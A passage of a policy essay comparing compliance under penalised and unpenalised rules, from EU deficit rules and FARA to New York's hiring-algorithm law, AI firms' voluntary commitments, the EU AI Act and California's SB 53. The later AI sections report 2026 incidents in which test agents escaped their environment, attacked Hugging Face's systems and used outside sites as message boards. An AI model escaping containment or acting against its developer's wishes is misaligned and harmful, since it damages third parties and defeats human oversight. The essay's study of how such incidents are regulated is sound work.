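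The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* compares each country's figures with four numerical rules on deficits, debt and spending, leaving aside the many exceptions the law allows. From 1998 to 2021, governments complied in just over half of cases. Sweden, Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Ireland complied in two-thirds or more, while Portugal, Greece, Italy and France complied in a third or less. All of these countries were under EU surveillance, but only those that use the euro could be fined, so the penalty cannot explain most of the variation.

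Compliance with the deficit rule mostly followed the economy. More than 80 per cent of member states met it in 2007, just before the financial crisis, when tax revenue was high. Four years earlier, the Council had refused to take the next step against Germany and France, the kind of public retreat that destroys an authority's reputation in Kreps and Wilson's model. The main exception to the pattern was in 2011–13, when compliance improved despite a weak economy. Most governments were then under a formal correction procedure or a rescue programme, and many feared that investors, who can act without a Council vote, would stop lending to them.

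Governments pay attention to the thresholds the EU sets. After 2011, officials treated a country as broadly compliant with the rules on spending and underlying deficits if it missed the target by no more than 0.5 per cent of GDP. Misses then tended to settle around that figure. Church members in Bavaria similarly paid just over €10 to avoid a check.

Statement's *Most EU Countries Breach Deficit and Debt Rules* (2026) reports that eleven member states exceeded the 3 per cent deficit limit in 2025, so the lack of deficit fines does not mean that governments obey the rules. The EU knows who has broken them because governments publish the figures, but the ministers who would have to vote for a fine may need the same leniency one day.

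### What the milder steps contribute

Medicare officials and the FCC both hold a power that could close an institution. A cited hospital receives a list of faults and a deadline, and it knows that Medicare will end its participation if it does nothing. ABC, by contrast, faced a review of whether its stations served "the public interest", a standard so vague that the network could not know which programmes would satisfy the FCC. Milder steps make the threat of closure more believable, as Ayres and Braithwaite argued with their enforcement pyramid, and they also show the offender how to avoid it.

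The steps that come before a final sanction also help the authority in court. By the time Medicare officials terminate a hospital's contract, they have recorded a violation and invited a correction, and the hospital has failed to make one. The FCC had no such history with ABC when it ordered the early licence renewals, and the judge stopped it before any hearing on them. The Education Department had the same problem when it threatened California's $4.9 billion in funding.

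However, adding steps is not enough if none of them burdens the offender. Under the EU's procedure, a government that ignored the first recommendation received further decisions and new deadlines. The fine was the first step that would have taken money from Spain or Portugal, and the Council backed down at that point. By contrast, a correction plan takes up a hospital's staff time and perhaps requires new equipment, and the office that imposes fines can act even after officials have accepted the plan.

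Peach Bottom adds a further condition, that a company must believe warnings could lead to closure. Philadelphia Electric had received plenty of warnings from INPO but apparently did not believe they would. This fits Braithwaite's later proposal that a few cases must escalate towards the top sanction. Medicare officials imposed the top sanction about once a year.

However, like clinical trial sponsors that miss deadlines, hospitals can wait until they are caught before complying. If closure were the only sanction, it might in principle frighten people into complying from the start, since they would get no warning first. In these cases, the threat of closure seems to have frightened people mainly where complying was easy or where the authority controlled something else they wanted.

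### Foreign agents register after prosecutions resume

Some laws go unused because the authority has lost interest in them, and when enforcement suddenly resumes, it shows whether people had been ignoring them. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938 requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign client to register with the Justice Department and report what they are paid. Deliberate violators can go to prison for up to five years.

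The Justice Department brought only seven criminal cases under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) between 1966 and 2015, according to a 2016 audit by its inspector general (DOJ OIG). Three of them ended in a conviction or guilty plea for violating FARA or conspiring to. The audit also found that the department had not asked a court to order anyone to register since 1991. The number of registrants fell from a peak of 916 in 1987, but disuse of the penalty was probably not the main cause, because the department introduced registration fees in 1993 and Congress exempted many lobbyists in 1995.

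The audit found that investigators and officials disagreed about what counted as a FARA case, which suggests that the law went unused because the authority lacked the will and a clear plan to enforce it. According to the broadcaster VOA, many lobbyists had concluded the same and ignored the duty to register.

This changed with the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. In October 2017 prosecutors charged Paul Manafort, who had run Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and his associate Rick Gates with offences that included violating FARA. In 2018 the government charged more than twenty people and organisations in cases involving FARA, more than in the previous 50 years together, according to the Department of Justice's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Fact Sheet* (2019). The table combines the fact sheet's figures with those in DeLacy (2018), *Foreign Agents Registration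 Act Registration Increases*, and a later count by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024).

| Year | New registrants | New individuals working for registrants |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 45 | 508 |
| 2016 | 69 | 553 |
| 2017 | 102 | 713 |
| 2019 (projected during the year) | 140 | 1,009 |
| 2024 | 120 | – |

Registrations had started to rise before prosecutors charged Manafort in October 2017. VOA reported in the summer of 2018 that there were 422 active registrants, 35 per cent more than in late 2016 and 24 per cent more than in October 2017. Those percentages imply roughly 313 registrants in late 2016 and 340 at the time of the charges. The total therefore rose by about 27 over most of a year before the charges and by about 82 in the nine months or so after them.

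The timing is good evidence that the prosecutions mattered, but the department was also changing other things. It had put more lawyers on FARA cases, and it began to publish its advice on who must register, which would help people who had honestly misunderstood the law. Thousands of lobbyists learned that the law existed from news coverage of Manafort. Foreign governments may also have been hiring more lobbyists. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, reports that disclosed spending by the most active countries rose sharply after 2016, though disclosed spending would also rise if more people complied with the law. Nobody knows how many people ought to register, so we can't calculate what share of them do.

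In February 2025 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, and disbanded the FBI task force that had supplied many of the cases. Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026), a law firm's annual review, found no significant new prosecutions in 2025 and a slight rise in all three kinds of registration. Registrations should have fallen if they depended on the month-to-month risk of prosecution.

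One year is too short to show that prosecutions had become unnecessary. The department continued most of its existing cases, and in November 2025 a judge sentenced the musician Pras Michel to 14 years in prison in a case that included secret lobbying (Mayer Brown, *FARA Enforcement in 2025*, 2026). Prosecutors also have five years to bring a charge, so a lobbyist who stopped registering in 2025 could face a less lenient administration in 2029. Dilme and Garrett's model would predict a slow decline as people forget the earlier cases. Firms may also keep registering out of habit once they have set up the paperwork.

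A firm that refuses outright to register can still go unpunished. In 2020 the department told AJ+, an American affiliate of the broadcaster Al Jazeera, to register within 30 days. More than five years later, AJ+ had neither registered nor been taken to court, according to FARA.us (2025), a website run by lawyers. The lawyers knew of no other such case.

### Texas and the missing selfie feature

Texas left its biometric-privacy law unused for 13 years. The law, passed in 2009, forbids companies from capturing a person's fingerprint, voiceprint or face geometry for commercial purposes unless they tell the person and get consent. The penalty is up to $25,000 for each violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue. No attorney general sued under it until February 2022, when Ken Paxton sued Facebook's owner, Meta. He sued Google that October.

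During those years Google apparently took the Texas law seriously for at least one product. In January 2018 its Arts & Culture app became popular for a feature that matched a user's selfie with a face in a painting. People in Texas and Illinois could not use the feature. Illinois had a similar law, but it let individuals sue, and some had already sued Google and Facebook. Fear of those lawsuits would explain why Google left out Illinois, but not why it left out Texas, where nobody had ever enforced the law.

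Google's decision not to offer the feature in Texas is one of the clearest signs that a dormant sanction can influence a very large company. If the feature had violated the law for a million Texan users, the maximum penalty would have been $25 billion. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying it would have meant an expected loss of $25 million, which a free novelty hardly justified. Google's lawyers may also have simply treated the two states alike, because the company gave up almost nothing by leaving out Texas as well.

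The companies were less cautious with products that mattered more to them. Facebook suggested names for the faces in Texans' photographs for about ten years. Google Photos grouped pictures by face, and Paxton's suit later alleged that this broke the law. The same unused penalty kept a novelty out of Texas but left core products in place. Similarly, FERPA may lead a college to refuse a journalist's request without making a school district rewrite its software contracts.

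Meta announced in November 2021, three months before Paxton sued, that it would shut down Facebook's face-recognition system, so enforcement by Texas did not end that practice either. By then Facebook had agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case in Illinois, and public opinion had turned against the technology. The Texas suit did visibly affect less intrusive products. In May 2022 Meta switched off some face filters and avatars in Texas and Illinois, although it maintained that they did not use face recognition.

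Meta settled with Texas for $1.4 billion in 2024, equal to the maximum penalty for 56,000 violations. Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2025 to settle claims that also covered location tracking and private browsing. Other companies now know that the penalty can be very large. But neither company admitted wrongdoing, and because both cases settled, no court decided how many violations occurred or what the penalty for each should be.

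## New York's hiring-algorithm law and AI companies' voluntary commitments

New York City's Local Law 144 resembles the Texas biometric law in the years before Texas enforced it. Companies that violate the New York law face daily fines, but only the authorities can pursue them, and the city does not appear to have fined anyone in more than three years. The law is also one of the oldest written specifically for AI, so outsiders have had time to check who obeys it. Over roughly the same period, leading AI companies made public promises to governments that carried no legal penalty, and researchers have checked whether the companies kept them.

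### What the hiring law requires

Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that rely heavily on such a tool to have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year, to publish a summary of the results on their websites, and to tell applicants that they use the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

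The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If the tool selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, by a rule of thumb in American discrimination law. Local Law 144 allows an employer to use a tool with a low ratio, but the employer must publish the ratio.

The fine is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day. An employer that ignored the law for a year would owe at most $547,500 if each day counted as one violation. But the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant. If it means one applicant, an employer with 100 applicants a day could in theory owe nearly $55 million over a year.

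Applicants cannot sue under the law. They can complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which has mostly waited for complaints. However, an applicant seldom knows that a tool contributed to her rejection, let alone whether the law covered it.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, Wright's team had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers. The team picked 391 employers at random from a longer list, mainly of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites for an audit or a notice. The researchers checked everything the students had found and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

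The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

Fourteen out of 267 is about 5 per cent, but that is not a compliance rate. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human judgement. Employers using the same software can therefore have different duties depending on how they describe their decisions, and outsiders cannot check those descriptions. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, or it may not use a tool the law covers. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

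The true compliance rate is very uncertain because it depends on how many of the 267 employers the law covered. Of the 26 that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. If those answers were honest and typical, the law covered about 31 of the 267, and 45 per cent of those had posted an audit. If it covered all 267, only 5 per cent had. Both assumptions are extreme. Employers with something to hide had little reason to reply, and some of the 267 surely used no such software. A wider search had found only 116 public audits by early November 2024, which is very few for a city with so many employers.

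Some employers probably had an audit done but did not publish it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, however, auditors said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with two low ratios before the students began their search, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool.

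An employer with bad results may save money by withholding them. Suppose it sees a 1 per cent chance of being fined the maximum for a full year, an expected penalty of $5,475. If publishing a low ratio raises its chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case by one percentage point, the expected cost of publishing is $20,000. An employer with good results doesn't face that added risk. A weak fine may therefore lead mainly employers with good results to publish audits, much as sponsors of clinical trials are more likely to publish results they like.

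Still, the law did change what some employers did. No earlier law had required these audits, so the employers that posted one very probably did so because of Local Law 144. One company told the researchers that it used hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, much as Google left its selfie feature out of Texas. It is unclear from the study whether these employers feared the fine or simply meant to obey the law.

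### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law in its first two years. DCWP received two complaints in that time, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a vendor's guide to the law.

When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's telephone hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline advised one caller to take the complaint to the employer supposedly breaking the law. Both work for a consultancy that carries out bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

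DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence, or how the company had posted the results. DCWP never confirmed these findings, and one company may account for several of them. But the gap between the two reviews is much wider than the one Telle found between officials' visits and self-reports in Norway.

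The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of companies with published audits, so all of them had at least done the most visible part of their duty. That made them atypical, and the review did not cover the far larger number of employers that had published nothing.

DCWP issued no fines, apparently because it missed violations and was reluctant to look for them. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified relying on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found, though it might look into some of them.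 An employer reading that reply could conclude that even a violation identified in a state auditor's report might have no consequences.

The city has since become more aggressive towards business in general. Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP in January 2026. His first initiatives concerned hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). By November the agency had more money and staff and a new research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's interests. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws.

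The lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) pass this warning on to employers in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, advising them not to assume that little visible enforcement means low risk. Repeating the Cornell search would show whether employers have followed this advice. There is some reason to doubt that they have, because the paper mills responded to fines but apparently not to formal orders.

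### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to have people try to provoke dangerous behaviour from their models, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to help users recognise AI-generated images and sound. They also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who had the weights could run the model without the company's controls.

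The White House attached no penalty to the commitments and set up no system for checking whether companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 specific actions and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had taken each one. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and action. They agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

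The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored higher than any of the other ten companies.

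The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but the company scores it describes fit the lower figure.) They scored next lowest on offering rewards for reporting flaws, averaging 34 per cent, and eight scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

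A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies mostly had not promised to publish evidence of what they did, and a company may have good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its model weights. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to guard. The researchers therefore faced much the same difficulty as the Cornell students, because a company could have several reasons for publishing nothing. The zeros for rewards are stronger evidence of broken promises. A reward for reporting flaws is useless unless people know about it, so a company that didn't advertise one very probably didn't offer one.

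Some of the high scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of them got full marks automatically because they made no models that produce either. The other half averaged 84 per cent. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but such reports are also good advertising.

The effect of the promises is harder to determine, because nobody scored the same companies before they signed, or similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories did better because the promises already suited the way they worked. The promises may have led to the Frontier Model Forum, since the companies had promised to set up or join a body for sharing safety information and four of them founded the Forum in the same month. But those four may have planned it before they made the promise.

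### A promise with a deadline

The next set of promises was easier to check because it called for a document by a set date. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They pledged to publish frameworks for dealing with severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. A company with no framework on its website after 10 February had missed the deadline and could not claim that the promise applied only to others.

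Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, announced that most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their commitments. Four more companies had joined after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve companies with published policies. The list included Meta and xAI, but eight of the twenty signatories were missing, including Mistral and Samsung, which had both signed in Seoul.

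Some of the twelve would have published anyway, since several companies had begun to issue such policies in September 2023, well before Seoul. By December 2025 the EU AI Act also required safety documents from some of the same companies. Even so, a few companies probably wrote a policy sooner than they otherwise would have because they had promised one by a set date and anyone could check whether they had kept that promise. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether companies follow their policies.

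### Whether the fine did better than the promises

| | New York's hiring law | White House promises | Seoul promise to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | $500 to $1,500 a day | None | None |
| Who has the duty | Unknown, because employers judge for themselves | 16 named companies | 20 named companies |
| What researchers counted | Audits posted by employers with New York jobs | Public evidence of 30 actions | Published safety policies |
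| Result | 14 of 267 (5%) | 53% on average | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| What a blank may mean | No such tool, a tool outside the law, or a violation | Action not taken, or taken in private | No policy published |

On these figures, the AI companies' voluntary commitments did far better than the fine in New York's law, but the figures measure different things. Most of the gap disappears if the law covered as few employers as their replies suggested.

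The AI companies had also volunteered, whereas New York's employers had no choice about the law. A company that expected to break a promise could decline to make it, so the AI companies that signed first may have been the most likely to behave well anyway, like the facilities with good records in Short and Toffel's study.

Twenty famous companies are much easier to monitor than thousands of employers. One researcher can check every signatory's website in a day, and journalists will report it if Meta misses a deadline. New York keeps no central register of bias audits, so the Cornell team needed a large group of students to search for them, and hardly any newspaper would report that an insurance company had failed to post a table of ratios. The AI companies also wanted governments to trust them while those governments were deciding how to regulate AI. Their promises were to last until regulations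 on the same issues came into force, so the threat of stricter rules may have encouraged compliance, as a penalty would, even though the promises appeared to carry no sanctions.

Publishing was also riskier for employers than for AI companies. An AI company writes its own safety policy and can make itself look responsible in it, while an employer has to publish somebody else's measurements, which a rejected applicant's lawyer may use against it. AI companies, too, seem to have disclosed much less where disclosure carried a risk, as with model weights. Employers would quite possibly have posted even fewer audits if they had only promised to post them and no law had required it.

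The law looks rather better if we compare what each arrangement added. Hardly any employer would have published a bias audit in the city's format without the law, so almost all of the few audits published can be attributed to it. The companies score higher on their voluntary commitments, but an unknown part of those scores reflects things they were already doing or had commercial reasons to do. Members of Responsible Care also made voluntary commitments, and they improved no faster than other firms.

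The New York record is good evidence that a fine written into law does not by itself produce widespread, visible compliance, at least where employers can decide that the law does not cover them and the authority barely looks for violations. It gives little reason to think that promises work better than fines. The effect we can see may also be due to the legal duty rather than the fine, and we cannot separate the two because no city has the same duty without a fine.

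New York could make its law much easier to evaluate by requiring every employer above a certain size to state publicly whether it uses a covered hiring tool. Failing to post a statement would then be a plain violation, and posting a false one would be riskier for an employer than saying nothing. DCWP could also send warning letters to a random half of the employers with no posted audit to test the letters' effect.

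The natural way to test the AI companies' voluntary commitments would be to compare signatories with similar developers that never signed. For the largest developers, this comparison can no longer isolate the commitments' effect, because California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act now back some of the same duties with fines.

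## AI laws with penalties in Europe and California

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both laws turn some of these companies' earlier promises into legal duties and provide for fines. As of early December 2026, no fine under either law was known, but authorities in Europe and the United States were investigating a series of accidents with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In the best-known accident, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

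### A year of duties without enforcement

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to document them, follow copyright rules and publish a summary of their training data. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. But the European Commission had no power to enforce these duties for the first year, as Gao Ya (2026) explains in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

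That year shows how companies behaved when they had a legal duty but faced no penalty for breaching it. The easiest duty for outsiders to check is publishing a training-data summary. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that by August 2026 many developers had published only sketchy information, or none. The Commission then wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published the summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

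We can't calculate a compliance rate from this because it is unclear how many companies the duty covers. The Act also gives providers until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025, so some of the missing summaries may not have been due yet.

The leading developers did more, at least on paper. The EU has a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they will meet their duties, though they may comply in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. They committed to reassess risks after a serious incident, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). On 31 July 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set out how its practices matched the code. Enforcement was due to begin two days later, which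 may have prompted the statement, but OpenAI also had European customers to reassure.

### From a letter to a recall

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand information, evaluate models and restrict access to them. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies when turnover is below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 million could in principle owe up to 30 per cent of its turnover.

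These powers form a much fuller enforcement pyramid than FERPA's. The AI Office can start with informal talks and then make a formal request for information. If the company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can also fine a company for a false or misleading answer, or for refusing access to a model. Before it orders a company to change anything, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. The most drastic order would be to recall a model from the European market.

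The fines for bad answers may be the easiest part of the law to use. To fine a company for managing risks badly, the Commission would have to show what good management would have been, and experts disagree about that. It needs little more than the request and the date to fine a company for not answering. The FDA has a similarly simple case when a sponsor's trial results are missing from the register, but it has never imposed its fine.

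The Commission unit that uses the new powers has only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It is more than three times the size of the team that handled FERPA complaints and has far fewer organisations to watch, but evaluating a frontier model takes much more skill than reviewing a parent's complaint. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office needed more political backing, resources and technical expertise.

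The office has at least made it easier for others to give it information. It has opened one channel for public complaints, another for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. An employee who has seen an unreported accident can tell the office far more about it than an outsider could.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the supervision before that date as very cooperative. His firm represents AI developers in the EU, so he saw it from their side.

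Press accounts differ on which companies received which questions. Radiocor's *AI*, an Italian wire report, describes about 30 companies answering questions on safety, transparency and copyright. Euractiv, which interviewed the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reports that the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies and the safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen wanted to know how these developers stopped people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model's use after release.

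Virkkunen also said that some developers had not received a request because her officials had been in close contact with them for months. Ayres and Braithwaite would approve of starting with conversation when a company cooperates. But the companies with the most dangerous models may be the ones treated informally.

That treatment soon became less friendly. On 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quoted Virkkunen as ready to do everything necessary to make companies meet their obligations. Ten days later, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI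 and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) gives Euronews's account that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, the AI Office judged them insufficient, and the office then sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed in a speech that requests had gone out but did not name the companies. If the report is right, the office escalated when voluntary disclosure fell short, as the theory recommends. It would also mean that two of the best-resourced companies in the industry, both signatories of the code of practice, did not volunteer enough to satisfy the regulator even after a public scandal.

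No fines or orders to restrict or recall a model were known by early December. Four months is too short a period to conclude much from that. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, has already warned that requests for information will not be enough to enforce the Act.

### Disputes over what the Act covers

The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. According to Gao, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

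An earlier accident, in May, involved RubyGems, an online register of software. Independent researchers made it public in September, and a Commission spokesperson quoted in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report. OpenAI said that its agents had used the register for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' more serious claims. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. According to Cornelißen's timeline, the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about it, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it.

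Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, which would have some legal support. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that the Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. They add that the Hugging Face attack arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. Herbosch (2026), however, concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable, though he thinks future incidents may not be.

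A more basic dispute is how the Act applies to models that a company is still testing. The Act regulates products, and much of it depends on whether a company has placed a model on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before that point. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption excludes testing entirely. The Commission says that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement.

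No court has decided between these readings, and the accidents of 2026 mostly happened in testing. A company estimating its expected penalty must therefore allow for the chance that a court would find the Act did not apply. Schools were in much the same position under FERPA, whose meaning was still unsettled when the government tried to enforce it after half a century of negotiation.

The power to recall a model is also poorly suited to these accidents, because a recall does nothing about a model that no customer ever had. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, considers market restrictions one of the Act's strongest tools, but points out that a company can reply that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. Pandit would therefore like regulators to consider measures such as restricting test models' internet access until the company has fixed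 the problem.

### California lets companies write their own rules

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and they must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The law allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Texas also lets only its attorney general enforce its biometric-privacy law, which went unused for 13 years.

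SB 53 lets each company decide what its safety framework must achieve, but a company that breaks its published framework can be penalised. In effect, the law adds a fine to the kind of promise that companies made in Seoul.

The first public allegation of a violation came within weeks, in February 2026, when The Midas Project said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity abilities as high, and The Midas Project argued that the company's own framework required extra safeguards at that level to prevent a model from acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

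The attorney general is not known to have brought a case over the allegation, so we don't know which reading a court would accept. But the exchange shows a weakness in the law. A company that writes its own rule can loosen the next version, and the fine gives it a reason to. The fine could therefore make companies' promises vaguer without making their conduct any safer. New York's employers have a similar freedom when they decide for themselves whether the hiring law covers their software.

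### The case for "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report whose lead writer was Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, defends the approach behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. The report presents SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because the law produces evidence that lawmakers can use to write later rules.

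The "trust" in the phrase means letting companies design their own precautions, since they have much of the technical expertise, and having them disclose evidence that the precautions work. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. On this view, the law could succeed without anyone ever paying a fine, as long as it produced reliable information.

Whether it can do so depends on the verification. In Norway, officials' visits revealed far more violations than importers' self-reports did. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They also treat the level of detail in safety frameworks as a choice that the state has yet to make, and a strict choice would answer part of the problem that GPT-5.3-Codex exposed. (Since working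 on the report, one of its authors has moved to Anthropic, another to California's emergency services office, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.)

The evidence should come from mandatory incident reports, but the reporting duty has produced little so far. A company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. State officials thought the Hugging Face attack fell below that threshold, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met it.

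SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which both take effect at the beginning of 2027. They shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. They define an incident in essentially the same way as SB 53, so companies will have to report sooner but hardly more often.

Under such a definition, a company could lose control of its agents dozens of times and report none of it without breaking the law. Deterrence, poor detection and an unwilling authority can all explain a count of zero penalties, but so can a law that doesn't prohibit the conduct that worries people. The definition may leave out many incidents. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by a British research centre, recorded more than 300 cases of AI "out of control" in July 2026 and 1,600 in the year up to then, according to Radiocor. The observatory's definition is presumably much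 broader than any of these laws', and many of the cases may be trivial.

### A lawsuit under older laws

*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The state accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). In his announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

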